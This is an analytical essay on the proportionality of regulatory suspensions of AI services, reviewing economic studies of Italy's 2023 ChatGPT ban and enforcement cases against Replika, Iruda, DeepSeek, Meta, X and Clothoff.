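Three weeks into the ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install, and only developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not change significantly, and Kreitmeir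 and Raschky found no effect on developers who listed no organisation.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of chatbot use in Italy, still cites the 2023 version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper for a significant fall in coding productivity followed by a recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky had replaced that version a year before the study came out.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reached a very different conclusion. They enlarged the sample to 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared the last Monday to Thursday before the ban with the first Monday to Thursday after it, which excluded Easter. They also recorded whether a user had done anything productive on a given day, such as uploading code or closing an issue (a bug report or request attached to a project), instead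 of recording releases.

Across all users, output did not change significantly. Less experienced users, with accounts created in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban, but this gain then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users produced as much as before but did less routine work. On an average day 2% of them closed an issue, and the ban lowered that share by about 0.8 percentage points.

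The results differ mainly because the two papers used different measures. The 2023 paper's headline result depended on releases, which are rare, by one group of users over two days, and its broader measures showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper used only broad measures, in which releases were a small part of the total, and covered more than four times as many users.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cited a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They conceded that ChatGPT might also simply have distracted beginners.

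The beginners' gain is uncertain, however. The study tested many outcomes at once, which makes a chance finding more likely. After correction for this, the rise in accepted changes remained significant at the 5% level, but the rise in the amount of work did not. A placebo test that set the ban one week earlier also showed a significant fall in accepted changes across all users, so this measure can change without a ban.

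### Why two GitHub studies disagree

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, also studied the ban with GitHub data and found clear losses, which were largest among beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four during it | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
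| Main measure | Whether a user produced anything on a given day | Number of projects started, code uploads and proposed changes per week |
| Effect on all users | None that was significant | 6.4% fall during the ban |
| Effect on beginners | About 10% more likely to produce something, for two days | 15.2% fall during the ban |
| Who counts as a beginner | Roughly the newer half of accounts | The newest quarter of accounts |

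Bonabi and colleagues thought that the earlier study, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, had missed the losses because it covered so few days, but their own results cast doubt on this. When they restricted the ban period to its first week, the fall was 8.7%, larger than over the full four weeks. In their week-by-week estimates, output in the first week of the ban was 7.9% lower than in the last week before it. Those two weeks cover nearly the same days that the earlier study compared.

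A more likely explanation is that the teams counted output differently. A few prolific developers upload a large share of all code. If one of them makes 40 uploads in a week instead of 60, the total falls sharply, but that developer may still have produced something every day, so Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure would not change. They still found a gain for beginners when they repeated their analysis with the number of actions, but they used logarithms, which also reduce the weight of the most prolific users. The teams also chose different comparison countries, and Bonabi and colleagues paired Italian users with similar users abroad. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered most.

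Bonabi and colleagues' study gives the better estimate of the total amount of code, because it covers the whole ban and counts all the work. Experiments it cites, in which programmers finished tasks faster with a coding assistant, also make a loss more plausible than a gain. But the 6.4% fall is an average over the month. The fall was clear in the first week, close to zero in the third and borderline in the fourth.

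Bonabi and colleagues also found that developers began using 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them, though this drop was only borderline significant. After ChatGPT returned, developers' participation in code reviews and discussions rose 9.6% above its level before the ban. They treat this rise as a benefit of access, but Italians had the same access before the ban, so something else probably contributed. Beginners' output was still 8.5% below its earlier level in the four weeks after the service returned, although this drop was also only borderline significant.

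A 6.4% fall in output over four weeks equals about 0.5% of a year's output, and the 15.2% fall among beginners equals about 1.2%. These are averages over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so developers who depended on it lost more than the average.

### Companies and their investors

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a working paper, examined share prices during the ban. It matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and the United Kingdom that were in the same industry and had similar size and profitability. It classed industries as exposed if ChatGPT could do or speed up their work, mainly information and professional services. Over the four weeks of the ban, the exposed Italian companies underperformed by about 9%, after allowing for how such companies fared elsewhere in Europe. Smaller companies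 underperformed larger ones by 7.1%, and newer companies underperformed older ones by 6.8%.

Bertomeu et al.'s explanation is that ChatGPT gives small companies cheap access to abilities that their larger rivals already have, so the ban protected the rivals. This would also fit their finding that the Italian market as a whole did not move significantly. Yet *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), a news item from Bertomeu's business school, had a headline about how the ban had hurt businesses and the economy.

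A 9% fall is far too large to reflect only the loss of a chatbot for four weeks. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, a month's profit is only about 0.6% of its value. Investors would have needed to expect lasting damage, and the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggested that the ban had made investors less confident in such companies' prospects under Italian privacy regulation. If so, most of the cost came from the fear of further orders, and a fixed end date would not have removed it. The estimate could also reflect unrelated news, because it gave more weight to companies with a higher market value, and events at one or two of them could change the result. A placebo test, based on a worsened outlook for Italy's credit rating in August 2022, showed no similar fall, but it could not detect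 such news.

This is the only measurement of how the ban affected small firms as customers, but the firms it counted as small were not very small. They were those below the median for their industry, and the median company in the sample was worth €315 million. The data exclude unlisted start-ups with only a few months' funding, which may have had the fewest alternatives. Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, complained during the ban that many start-ups were using ChatGPT as a work tool, but nobody measured what they lost.

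*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version of the working paper published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, concentrates on financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors. Its abstract does not mention the stock market findings of 9% underperformance and losses for small and new companies. It keeps two other findings from the working paper. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which tends to happen when traders worry that others know more than they do.

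The analyst comparison is the stronger evidence. Because both groups follow the same company, news about that company cannot explain why only the Italian group slowed down. In the working paper, which covered 177 analysts and 112 Italian companies, the chance that the Italian group issued a forecast in a given month fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the foreign group. Unlike the GitHub studies, the journal version also checked whether AI use fell. It used software that detects AI-written text and found signs that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The drop in forecasts was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted, and their forecasts also became less accurate.

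### Hotel guests

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. It found that people wrote more reviews when they had ChatGPT, at least on desktop computers. The later journal version covered 117,816 reviews of 4,909 hotels, according to a summary by Science Says, *AI-written reviews are more extreme* (2026). With ChatGPT available, there were 2% more reviews, they were 9% longer, and the negative ones were harsher and more subjective.

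The loss of these reviews is hard to call a cost. Travellers may have had slightly less to read, but hoteliers received milder complaints, and reviews that people wrote themselves may have served readers better. The study is useful mainly as a sign of how far ChatGPT had spread into ordinary writing within four months of its launch.

### Getting around the ban

Users could get around OpenAI's block with a virtual private network (VPN) or with Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs of both in Google searches and Tor usage data, using other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's index, which sets a country's peak at 100. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points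 for the week. That week, about 9% more people used Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to block, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

The searches rose and fell quickly, which is consistent with people finding a way in and then no longer looking, though it does not prove that they got through. Bonabi and colleagues ran a check that counted only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had yet set up a virtual private network. The search data undermine that check because they suggest that many Italians set one up in the first few days.

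Evasion makes the measured effects too small, because some people in the Italian group kept using ChatGPT. If half of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those evaded the ban, only 37.5% of developers lost the tool, and an average fall in output of 6.4% would mean that those developers produced about 17% less on average. The beginners' gain in the 2024 paper, if it is real, would also be larger among those who lost access.

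Some users could evade the ban more easily than others. Kreitmeir and Raschky, like Bertomeu and colleagues, pointed out that many organisations forbid virtual private networks on their devices. Independent programmers can install what they like, so the ban probably affected employees of companies with strict security rules the most.

### What the evidence means for proportionality

The measured harms were modest and mostly temporary. Developers wrote somewhat less code for a month, analysts issued fewer forecasts, and the large reported effect on share prices is doubtful. If the Garante could have obtained the changes it wanted only by suspending the service, harms of this size would hardly have made the order disproportionate.

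The case for the order is weaker on necessity, because even a small loss to users was avoidable if a rectification period would have produced much the same changes. Evasion also counts against the order's suitability, because it reduced the protection as well as the loss to users. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network were still giving OpenAI personal data, and a twelve-year-old could use one too.

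The studies leave out most ChatGPT users. Nobody measured the effect on students, translators, shopkeepers or people who used it to write official letters in a second language. The Garante had none of the studies' findings when it acted, and a regulator considering a suspension today would have little more evidence about the effects of its own decision.

A similar ban would now harm users much more. ChatGPT was four months old in March 2023, and few organisations had built their work around it. In 2026 companies run AI models inside their products and leave them to carry out long tasks, so a suspension can stop a whole process. Beginners would probably no longer benefit, since any gain in 2023 depended on a model that gave wrong answers to about half of the programming questions in the test. Those who have always worked with AI would also have fewer skills to rely on without it, and the beginners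 in Bonabi and colleagues' study had not fully recovered a month after the ban ended.

Competition has made losing one chatbot less disruptive for casual users than it was in 2023. During the ban, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, but general chatbots were scarce. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European launch to May 2024 and Bard's to July 2023. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, so both rivals were probably unavailable. A casual user today can open another chatbot within minutes. A company that has built its software around one model needs much longer to test and adapt a replacement, and an order against several providers at once would leave it with no replacement.

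Economists do not appear to have studied any later suspension in this way. The evidence from the Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026, for example, is mainly customer complaints, which show that some users lost a great deal but cannot show the average loss.

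## Two small companies: Replika in Italy and Iruda in South Korea

OpenAI could withstand losing its Italian users for four weeks, but a start-up with one product and a few months of cash might not survive such an order. This is the most common objection to suspending small companies. Two makers of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and friendship, provide some evidence. Luka, a small San Francisco company, had to withdraw its app Replika from Italy in 2023. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, withdrew its chatbot Iruda in 2021 after public complaints, without being ordered to. The South Korean privacy regulator fined it three months later.

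### The order against Replika

Replika lets users create a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante's president used the same urgent procedure to limit Luka's processing of the data of users in Italy, with immediate effect.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) sets out the grounds. Journalists who tested the app had reported replies wholly unsuitable for children. The Garante then checked the sign-up process and found it asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even when they said they were underage. The Garante's president also thought an app designed to influence moods increased the risk to emotionally fragile users.

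The privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data or on what legal basis. A contract could not be that basis, because Italian law does not let minors make contracts of this kind. Since Luka could not tell children from adults, the order covered everyone in Italy.

The case for urgency was stronger against Replika than against ChatGPT, because the danger was specific and the Garante had itself confirmed that Replika had no age check. But the order does not seem to have deterred OpenAI, since ChatGPT also lacked an age check when the Garante acted against it. OpenAI may have thought that a case about sexual content did not concern it, or may not have noticed an order against such a small company.

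### At least 162 days offline

Luka stopped the service in Italy and told the Garante on 3 March that it had blocked both the app and the website there, according to the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante's later decision fining the company. Luka asked the authority to lift the order on 31 March and again on 26 April. On 22 June the Garante put the order on hold, subject to six conditions, including an updated privacy policy, an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to stop children from immediately trying again with a false date of birth.

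On 14 July Luka reported that it had met all six conditions and would apply the changes in Italy when the service reopened. Replika was therefore offline there for at least 162 days. The decision gives no reopening date, but the service had probably returned before the fine, because the Garante retested the sign-up process before fining Luka and ordered repairs rather than a new block.

| Days after the order | ChatGPT | Replika |
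|---|---|---|
| Garante sends its first questions | 5 | 63 |
| Company meets the Garante | 6 | 118 |
| Garante sets its conditions | 12 | 140 |
| Service returns | 29 | After day 162 |

Luka caused some of this delay. It took a month to answer the Garante's questions and claimed, contrary to the Garante's findings, that the app had an age gate before the order. But on 31 March Luka reported that it had added an age gate and a cooling-off period and updated its privacy policy. The Garante took another 83 days to publish conditions that largely repeated these measures. The ChatGPT case, which began the day before Luka's request, may have occupied the Garante. Two cases can't show that small companies generally wait longer, but a company that attracts less publicity and can afford fewer lawyers may well do so.

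### What users lost

Within days of the order, users in every country reported that Replika had stopped engaging in erotic roleplay, as The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion* recounts. Luka had sold this feature to subscribers. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with the Italian ban or pressure from investors (Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Yet two weeks later, in a letter to the Garante, Luka listed its restriction of sexual conversations among its responses to the order. Luka had a reason to give each account, so it is uncertain whether the order contributed to the change, although the timing suggests that it did.

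One user told Reuters that his companion was "a shell of her former self". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, measured the reaction in 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards. People posted four times as much in total, so the share of negative posts rose less sharply, from about a quarter to more than a third. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts containing phrases that suggested poor mental health rose from 4 to 63.

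The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts in early 2022. They also read 100 posts about serious mental health effects such as depression; 34 explicitly described such struggles and 32 blamed the changes to Replika. The study cannot show how common this distress was, because people who post in a Replika forum are probably more attached to the app than most users.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka gave users who had joined before February the option of restoring their old companions. Italians had lost the whole service, and nobody measured how they reacted. In a separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn losing various things for ever. They gave Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. A complete block of a companion app may therefore hurt its users more than the ChatGPT ban hurt most of ChatGPT's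 users.

### The fine of 2025

The Garante brought formal charges in February 2024. Luka neither answered them nor asked for a hearing. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, about $5.64 million according to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025). It found that on the day of the 2023 order Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of data, had not informed users properly and had not checked their ages.

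Its new tests also showed that the age check had achieved little. A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app. Anyone refused for being too young could try again at once in a private browser window with another email address, even one that did not exist. Luka had promised software that would recognise children from their conversations, but the software reacted only when users clearly said they were minors. The privacy policy was still only in English.

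The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults. IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns* describes the decision as a renewed ban, but the order let the service keep running. The suspension led Luka to add an age gate within two months, but the Garante took nearly two years to find out how easily children could get past it, or at least to act on it. Testing the age gate a few weeks after the reopening would have made the order more effective with little effort.

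Luka appealed. It had told the Garante in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible for the case. The Garante rejected this because Luka neither named a Dutch company nor supplied documents. If Luka can prove the claim in court, the judgment that annulled OpenAI's fine gives it a strong argument. The Garante has also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model. In January 2025, three American advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the company's marketing was deceptive and its app encouraged emotional dependence.

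### Iruda

Scatter Lab built Iruda from private conversations on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, which it had collected through its apps Science of Love and Text At. Lee (2021) reported in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* that the company used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without their consent. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda in January 2021 after the chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities and people complained about the use of their messages.

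On 13 January civic groups called for strict punishment, according to Asia Business Daily. The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, began investigating that month and announced on 28 April that Scatter Lab must correct its practices and pay 103.3 million won, or $92,900 (Yonhap, *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach*, 2021). It was the commission's first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*.

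The fine came to about 15 US cents for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. A fine that small would hardly deter a company that expected its chatbot to succeed. Public anger led Scatter Lab to withdraw the chatbot without an order, which stopped the harm three months before the commission made any decision.

Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in 2022, more than a year after withdrawing it. The company had other products to fall back on, including Science of Love, which had 7.5 million downloads by 2020, according to Verdict. It is unclear whether the money for the new version came from those products, investors or both. Either way, Scatter Lab was in a better position than a start-up that had withdrawn its only product.

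### What the runway arithmetic shows

Replika earned about $2 million a month in early 2023, according to Reuters' *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. That is roughly $66,000 a day. Luka told the Garante that Italians were a minimal proportion of its users. If they supplied 2% of its revenue, 162 days offline in Italy cost it about $213,000. The fine was 26 times that estimate and close to a quarter of a year's revenue at the 2023 rate. The fine could exceed 4% of turnover because the GDPR's €20 million ceiling applied instead.

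The company kept growing, from 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023 to 500,000 by June 2024 (Hinchliffe and Abrams (2024), in *AI chatbots are stereotyped as for lonely men*). By then it had moved romantic companions into a separate app, Blush, which would make it easier to restrict one service without stopping the other.

A worldwide suspension, by contrast, would have cost Luka about $10.7 million in revenue over 162 days. *Job opportunities*, a page run by ACME, one of Luka's investors, lists the company with 11 to 50 employees. If it had 50 employees paid $200,000 a year each, their pay alone would have come to $4.4 million over that period. Luka had raised only about $11.2 million from investors in total, according to NeuronFeed's *What Replika Is*, a company profile that may not be exact. It could have survived only with a large reserve, new investment or severe job cuts.

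For Scatter Lab, withdrawing Iruda probably cost more than the 103 million won fine. If 20 people spent a year on a new version at 50 million won each, they would cost a billion won, nearly ten times the fine. The real team's size could change this figure considerably, but even three people would cost 150 million won.

Luka's case shows that a block in one country can cost a small company little too, if most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. Assuming Italy provided 2% of Luka's revenue, an Italian company with the same total revenue, all of it from Italy, would have lost 50 times as much. Suspensions may therefore harm a country's own start-ups most, even when regulators treat every company alike.

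### Whether small companies deserve gentler treatment

A company that could last only 40 days without revenue, like the example in the first section, would have closed 100 days before the Garante set its conditions for Replika. It would have had no chance to fix its product, and its users would have lost the service permanently. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* notes that people can lose a companion chatbot when its maker goes bankrupt. An order meant to protect fragile users could therefore cause the kind of loss that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

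On the other hand, these companies' small size did not limit the harm they could do. Luka had two million users and at most a few dozen staff, and Scatter Lab used the private messages of 600,000 people. Small companies may also be unable to pay fines. In July 2025 the South Korean commission decided not to fine Jobboss, a company that had unlawfully collected employees' identity numbers, because it had closed and had no capital left (Asia Business Daily). It still imposed a separate penalty of 10 million won each on the company and its representative. Penalties on individuals can reach the people behind an insolvent firm, but they do not stop a harmful service while it is running.

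The survival of Luka and Scatter Lab is weak evidence that start-ups can cope with suspension. Start-ups that fail after an order attract less attention, and those that never launch because they fear one leave almost no record. Neither case resembles an order that stops a start-up's only product in its main market, since Luka lost only a small part of its market and Scatter Lab chose when to withdraw.

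### Milder orders

Regulators could reduce the risk of closing a company without giving up the power to act quickly. The simplest change would be for an urgent order to lapse after 30 days unless the regulator had listed its conditions for lifting the order. Under that rule, Luka would have known what to do by early March. The regulator could still extend an order against a company that refused to cooperate.

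Regulators can also restrict only the dangerous feature. In June 2023 Luka offered to reopen in Italy without sexual conversations and to limit romantic ones to paying users, whose card details would serve as an additional age check. A similar restriction in February would have dealt with the most urgent danger to children, and the faults in the privacy policy could have waited. But it would not have removed the risk to emotionally fragile adults, and users' reaction to losing the roleplay feature shows that changing a companion's behaviour can cause distress.

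De Freitas and colleagues tested whether letting users return to the old version would soften that effect. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those whose companion became cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could go back to the old version. Those whose companion stayed the same, with no option to go back, rated it at 8. The option to return therefore helps, but it doesn't make an abrupt change harmless.

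Regulators could also ban new sign-ups and let existing users stay. In Replika's case, nobody knew which existing users were children, but an order could have let paying subscribers continue and excluded everyone else until Luka checked their ages. Only one user in eight paid, so this would have removed most children with little loss of revenue, although some would have kept access through a parent's card.

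Under such an order, the company in the first section, with €2 million in cash, would lose perhaps 5% of its subscribers a month without replacing them. Its money would last about 90 days, compared with 40 under a full suspension and 100 with no order. The company would have time to make repairs but still have a reason to hurry. The same order would not have suited Iruda, because letting existing users continue would have done nothing for the people Scatter Lab had wronged by using their messages.

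## DeepSeek and Meta: different orders for the same conduct

Each case so far involved one product and one regulator, so it is hard to tell whether the outcome came from the kind of order or from the company that received it. In early 2025, Italy and South Korea acted about two weeks apart against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and chose different measures. In the summer of 2024, Ireland and Brazil had also chosen different measures against Meta's plan to train AI models on people's public posts.

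### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, run DeepSeek, and neither has an office outside China. Italians could use the chatbot on the web from November 2023, but it became famous only after the companies released an app worldwide on 15 January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked them what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer, as ThePrint reported.

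The companies behind DeepSeek answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante's board prohibited them from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) gives the reasons.

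The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. Under the law's preamble, a website does not count as such an offer merely because people in the EU can open it. This gave DeepSeek an argument, since its site had no Italian version and the company later said it had never advertised in Italy. But it had made its app available in Italian app stores, and the Garante considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy.

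In the ChatGPT case, the Garante acted on suspicion and then listed what OpenAI had to do to resume service. With DeepSeek, it immediately declared the processing unlawful. It objected that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that DeepSeek stored the data in China and had no representative in the EU, and that the company's reply had explained almost nothing. Although the Garante had only just opened its investigation, it called the limitation "definitive" and set no conditions for lifting it. DeepSeek could appeal within 60 days.

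The order had little practical effect, because the app had already left the stores. Italians who had downloaded it could still use it, and the website still worked. As Longo explained in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, Italian law lets authorities make internet providers block pirated football and illegal betting sites, but not services that break privacy law. The Garante wrote to an association of providers about the violation but could not demand a block. The association does not include the largest networks, and its members did not block DeepSeek. The Garante then sought help from the communications authority and considered asking parliament for a new law.

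On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, DeepSeek still answered officials at another Italian authority who were testing whether it behaved like a search engine. It had been excluded only from the app stores, although Theodore Christakis wrote for the Cross-Border Data Forum three months later that the ban had effectively excluded it from the Italian market. The ban still seems to be in force. The Garante's *Relazione sull’attività 2025*, a summary of its work published in July 2026, lists the order among the year's main actions and doesn't mention that it was lifted or that a final decision was made.

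### South Korea's recommended pause

The Personal Information Protection Commission, which had fined Scatter Lab in 2021, found that DeepSeek's app was passing user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, the commission then recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service during the repairs because it expected them to take a long time.

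DeepSeek had appointed legal representatives in South Korea the week before. It admitted that it had partly neglected the country's privacy law and accepted the recommendation, and its app left the Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February. The Sun Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea* noted that the website stayed open. The commission advised existing users not to enter personal information.

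In its first weeks, the Korean pause protected people about as much as the Italian ban did. In both countries, new users could not download the app, but existing users and website visitors could still use the service.

The two cases diverged after that. DeepSeek gave the Korean investigators documents about its overseas data transfers, an official said in Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek said it stopped sending the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance subsidiary, on 10 April, while downloads were still suspended (The Express Tribune). On 24 April the commission published its finding that DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without proper consent, and the data of 1.5 million Korean users may have been affected, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek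 transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

The commission told DeepSeek to find a legal basis for the transfers, delete the prompts it had already sent, publish a privacy policy in Korean, and identify and delete children's data. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that, by then, a new policy named the four foreign recipients and let users refuse the transfers. Users could also have their prompts deleted and keep them out of training. DeepSeek stated that it did not serve children under 14, but that rule does not itself verify users' ages.

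The commission could not yet confirm that Volcano Engine had deleted the old prompts. As with ChatGPT in Italy, the service resumed after the company changed its documents and settings, but before anyone had checked the fix that outsiders could not see.

### Commitments on warnings about errors

Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), also enforces consumer law. It objected that DeepSeek did not clearly tell users its chatbot could make things up. The only warning in the chat window was a short note that answers were "for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

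The AGCM sent its first notice on 2 April 2025 and received no reply, so in June it published the notice in its bulletin. By September DeepSeek had hired lawyers in Milan and was offering changes, which its *Formulario impegni* (2025) sets out. On 16 December the authority made the offer binding and closed the case without finding an infringement (AGCM, 2025).

DeepSeek had 90 days to add a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box and on the sign-up page, and to show Italian terms of use to anyone with an Italian internet address. It also promised technical work to reduce errors. If it breaks these commitments, the AGCM can fine it up to €10 million and, after repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days. The Italian warnings were in place by 30 April 2026, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*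 (2026).

The AGCM noted that this would be the first national version of DeepSeek's site in the world. One Italian authority had obtained an Italian version of a service for users whose data another had forbidden the company to process. The two measures are hard to reconcile, because DeepSeek has to check each visitor's internet address to show Italian terms to Italians, and EU law often treats that address as personal data. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), the communications authority, AGCOM, held that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. AGCOM reserved the right to act, though the AGCM disagreed with its view.

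The commitments took 258 days from the first notice, while the Garante issued its ban in two days. The slower procedure changed what Italian users see without a ruling that DeepSeek had broken the law, but it could not have been used to stop an urgent harm.

### Meta and X: stopping the training

The orders in the Meta cases restricted how the company could use data and left Facebook and Instagram running. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults in the EU. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead authority under the one-stop-shop rule, persuaded the company in June to pause the plan across the EU. The commission used the pause to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, and the board adopted one that December.

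Meta began training in May 2025, after a delay of almost a year. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it had by then improved its notices and the procedure for objecting, removed identifying details from the data and added filters to the models' output. Christakis wrote there that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal. That slightly overstates the change, because Meta still used the posts of adults who did not object.

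In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data for AI training and set a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for each day of noncompliance. Meta withdrew some of its generative AI features in Brazil while the order was in force. The authority lifted the order at the end of August after Meta submitted a compliance plan, which centred on telling people about the training and making it easier to refuse.

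Meta probably complied because it wanted to resume training in a very large market and avoid a longer fight with the authority. The daily fine can hardly have been the reason, since Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $450 million a day. The Irish pause lasted five times as long and produced more technical changes, but some of the extra time was spent on the European board's opinion, which also guides every other company training models in the EU.

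X, the social network, began training the chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts without waiting for the regulator. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission made an urgent application to the High Court to stop it. X undertook to stop the disputed processing permanently, and the case ended in September. No lead authority had used this power against an AI company before.

Meta showed the regulator its plan before acting on it, was delayed eleven months, and was then allowed to train. X started processing posts without doing so and had to stop permanently. This comparison is moderately encouraging evidence that a company fares better by coming forward. But X could use the posts until the commission intervened, and what a model has already learned from them is difficult to remove. A company that cares mainly about its next model might prefer X's position.

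The timing is also why a pause suits this conduct better than a fine. If a regulator stops the training in advance, no one's posts end up in the model, and users lose at most some new features. That makes proportionality much easier to show than it was for the ChatGPT order. But the regulator has to find out in time, which it can't do if a company collects the data quietly and then trains on it.

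### Clothoff

Clothoff is a website that turns uploaded photographs of clothed people into fake nude images. Its operator, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., is in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante opened an investigation in August 2025, and on 1 October it declared the operator's processing unlawful and limited the use of Italian users' data with immediate effect (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*). According to datenschutz notizen, the site had no age limit, did not check whether the person in the photograph had consented, and did not label its images as artificial.

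The Garante called its order against Clothoff provisional, although it had called its earlier order against DeepSeek definitive. The labels made little practical difference because the Garante could not make internet providers enforce either order. The people at risk from Clothoff are those in the photographs, who may not be users. Even if Clothoff refused every Italian visitor, someone in another country could still upload a picture of an Italian schoolgirl.

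OpenAI could add a privacy notice and keep its product, but Clothoff would have to get consent from everyone whose picture its customers upload, and most of its customers would probably leave. Setting conditions would therefore not persuade such a company to comply.

MEXC reported that in January 2026 the Garante issued a warning about AI services that make deepfakes, again naming Clothoff, alongside Grok and ChatGPT. It addressed the warning to users, whom Italian law can reach even when it cannot reach the operator. Users can also face criminal prosecution. The Garante sent prosecutors 65 reports of suspected crimes in 2025, up from 16 in 2024, and 54 of them concerned explicit images or videos shared without consent. These figures are not limited to AI images.

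### When a company decides to comply

A company under a suspension order can make the changes or give up the market. Let V be what the country's market is worth to it, e the share of that value which the order really takes away, and C the cost of the changes, including any business they destroy. A company that considers only money complies when

e × V > C.

Suppose the Italian market is worth €2 million to a company and the changes the regulator requires would cost €1 million. If the order only removes the company's app from the stores, and this costs it 30% of that value, it loses €600,000 by doing nothing and will not comply. If providers block the service completely, it loses €2 million by doing nothing, so it makes the changes. If the changes cost €3 million, it will not comply with either order.

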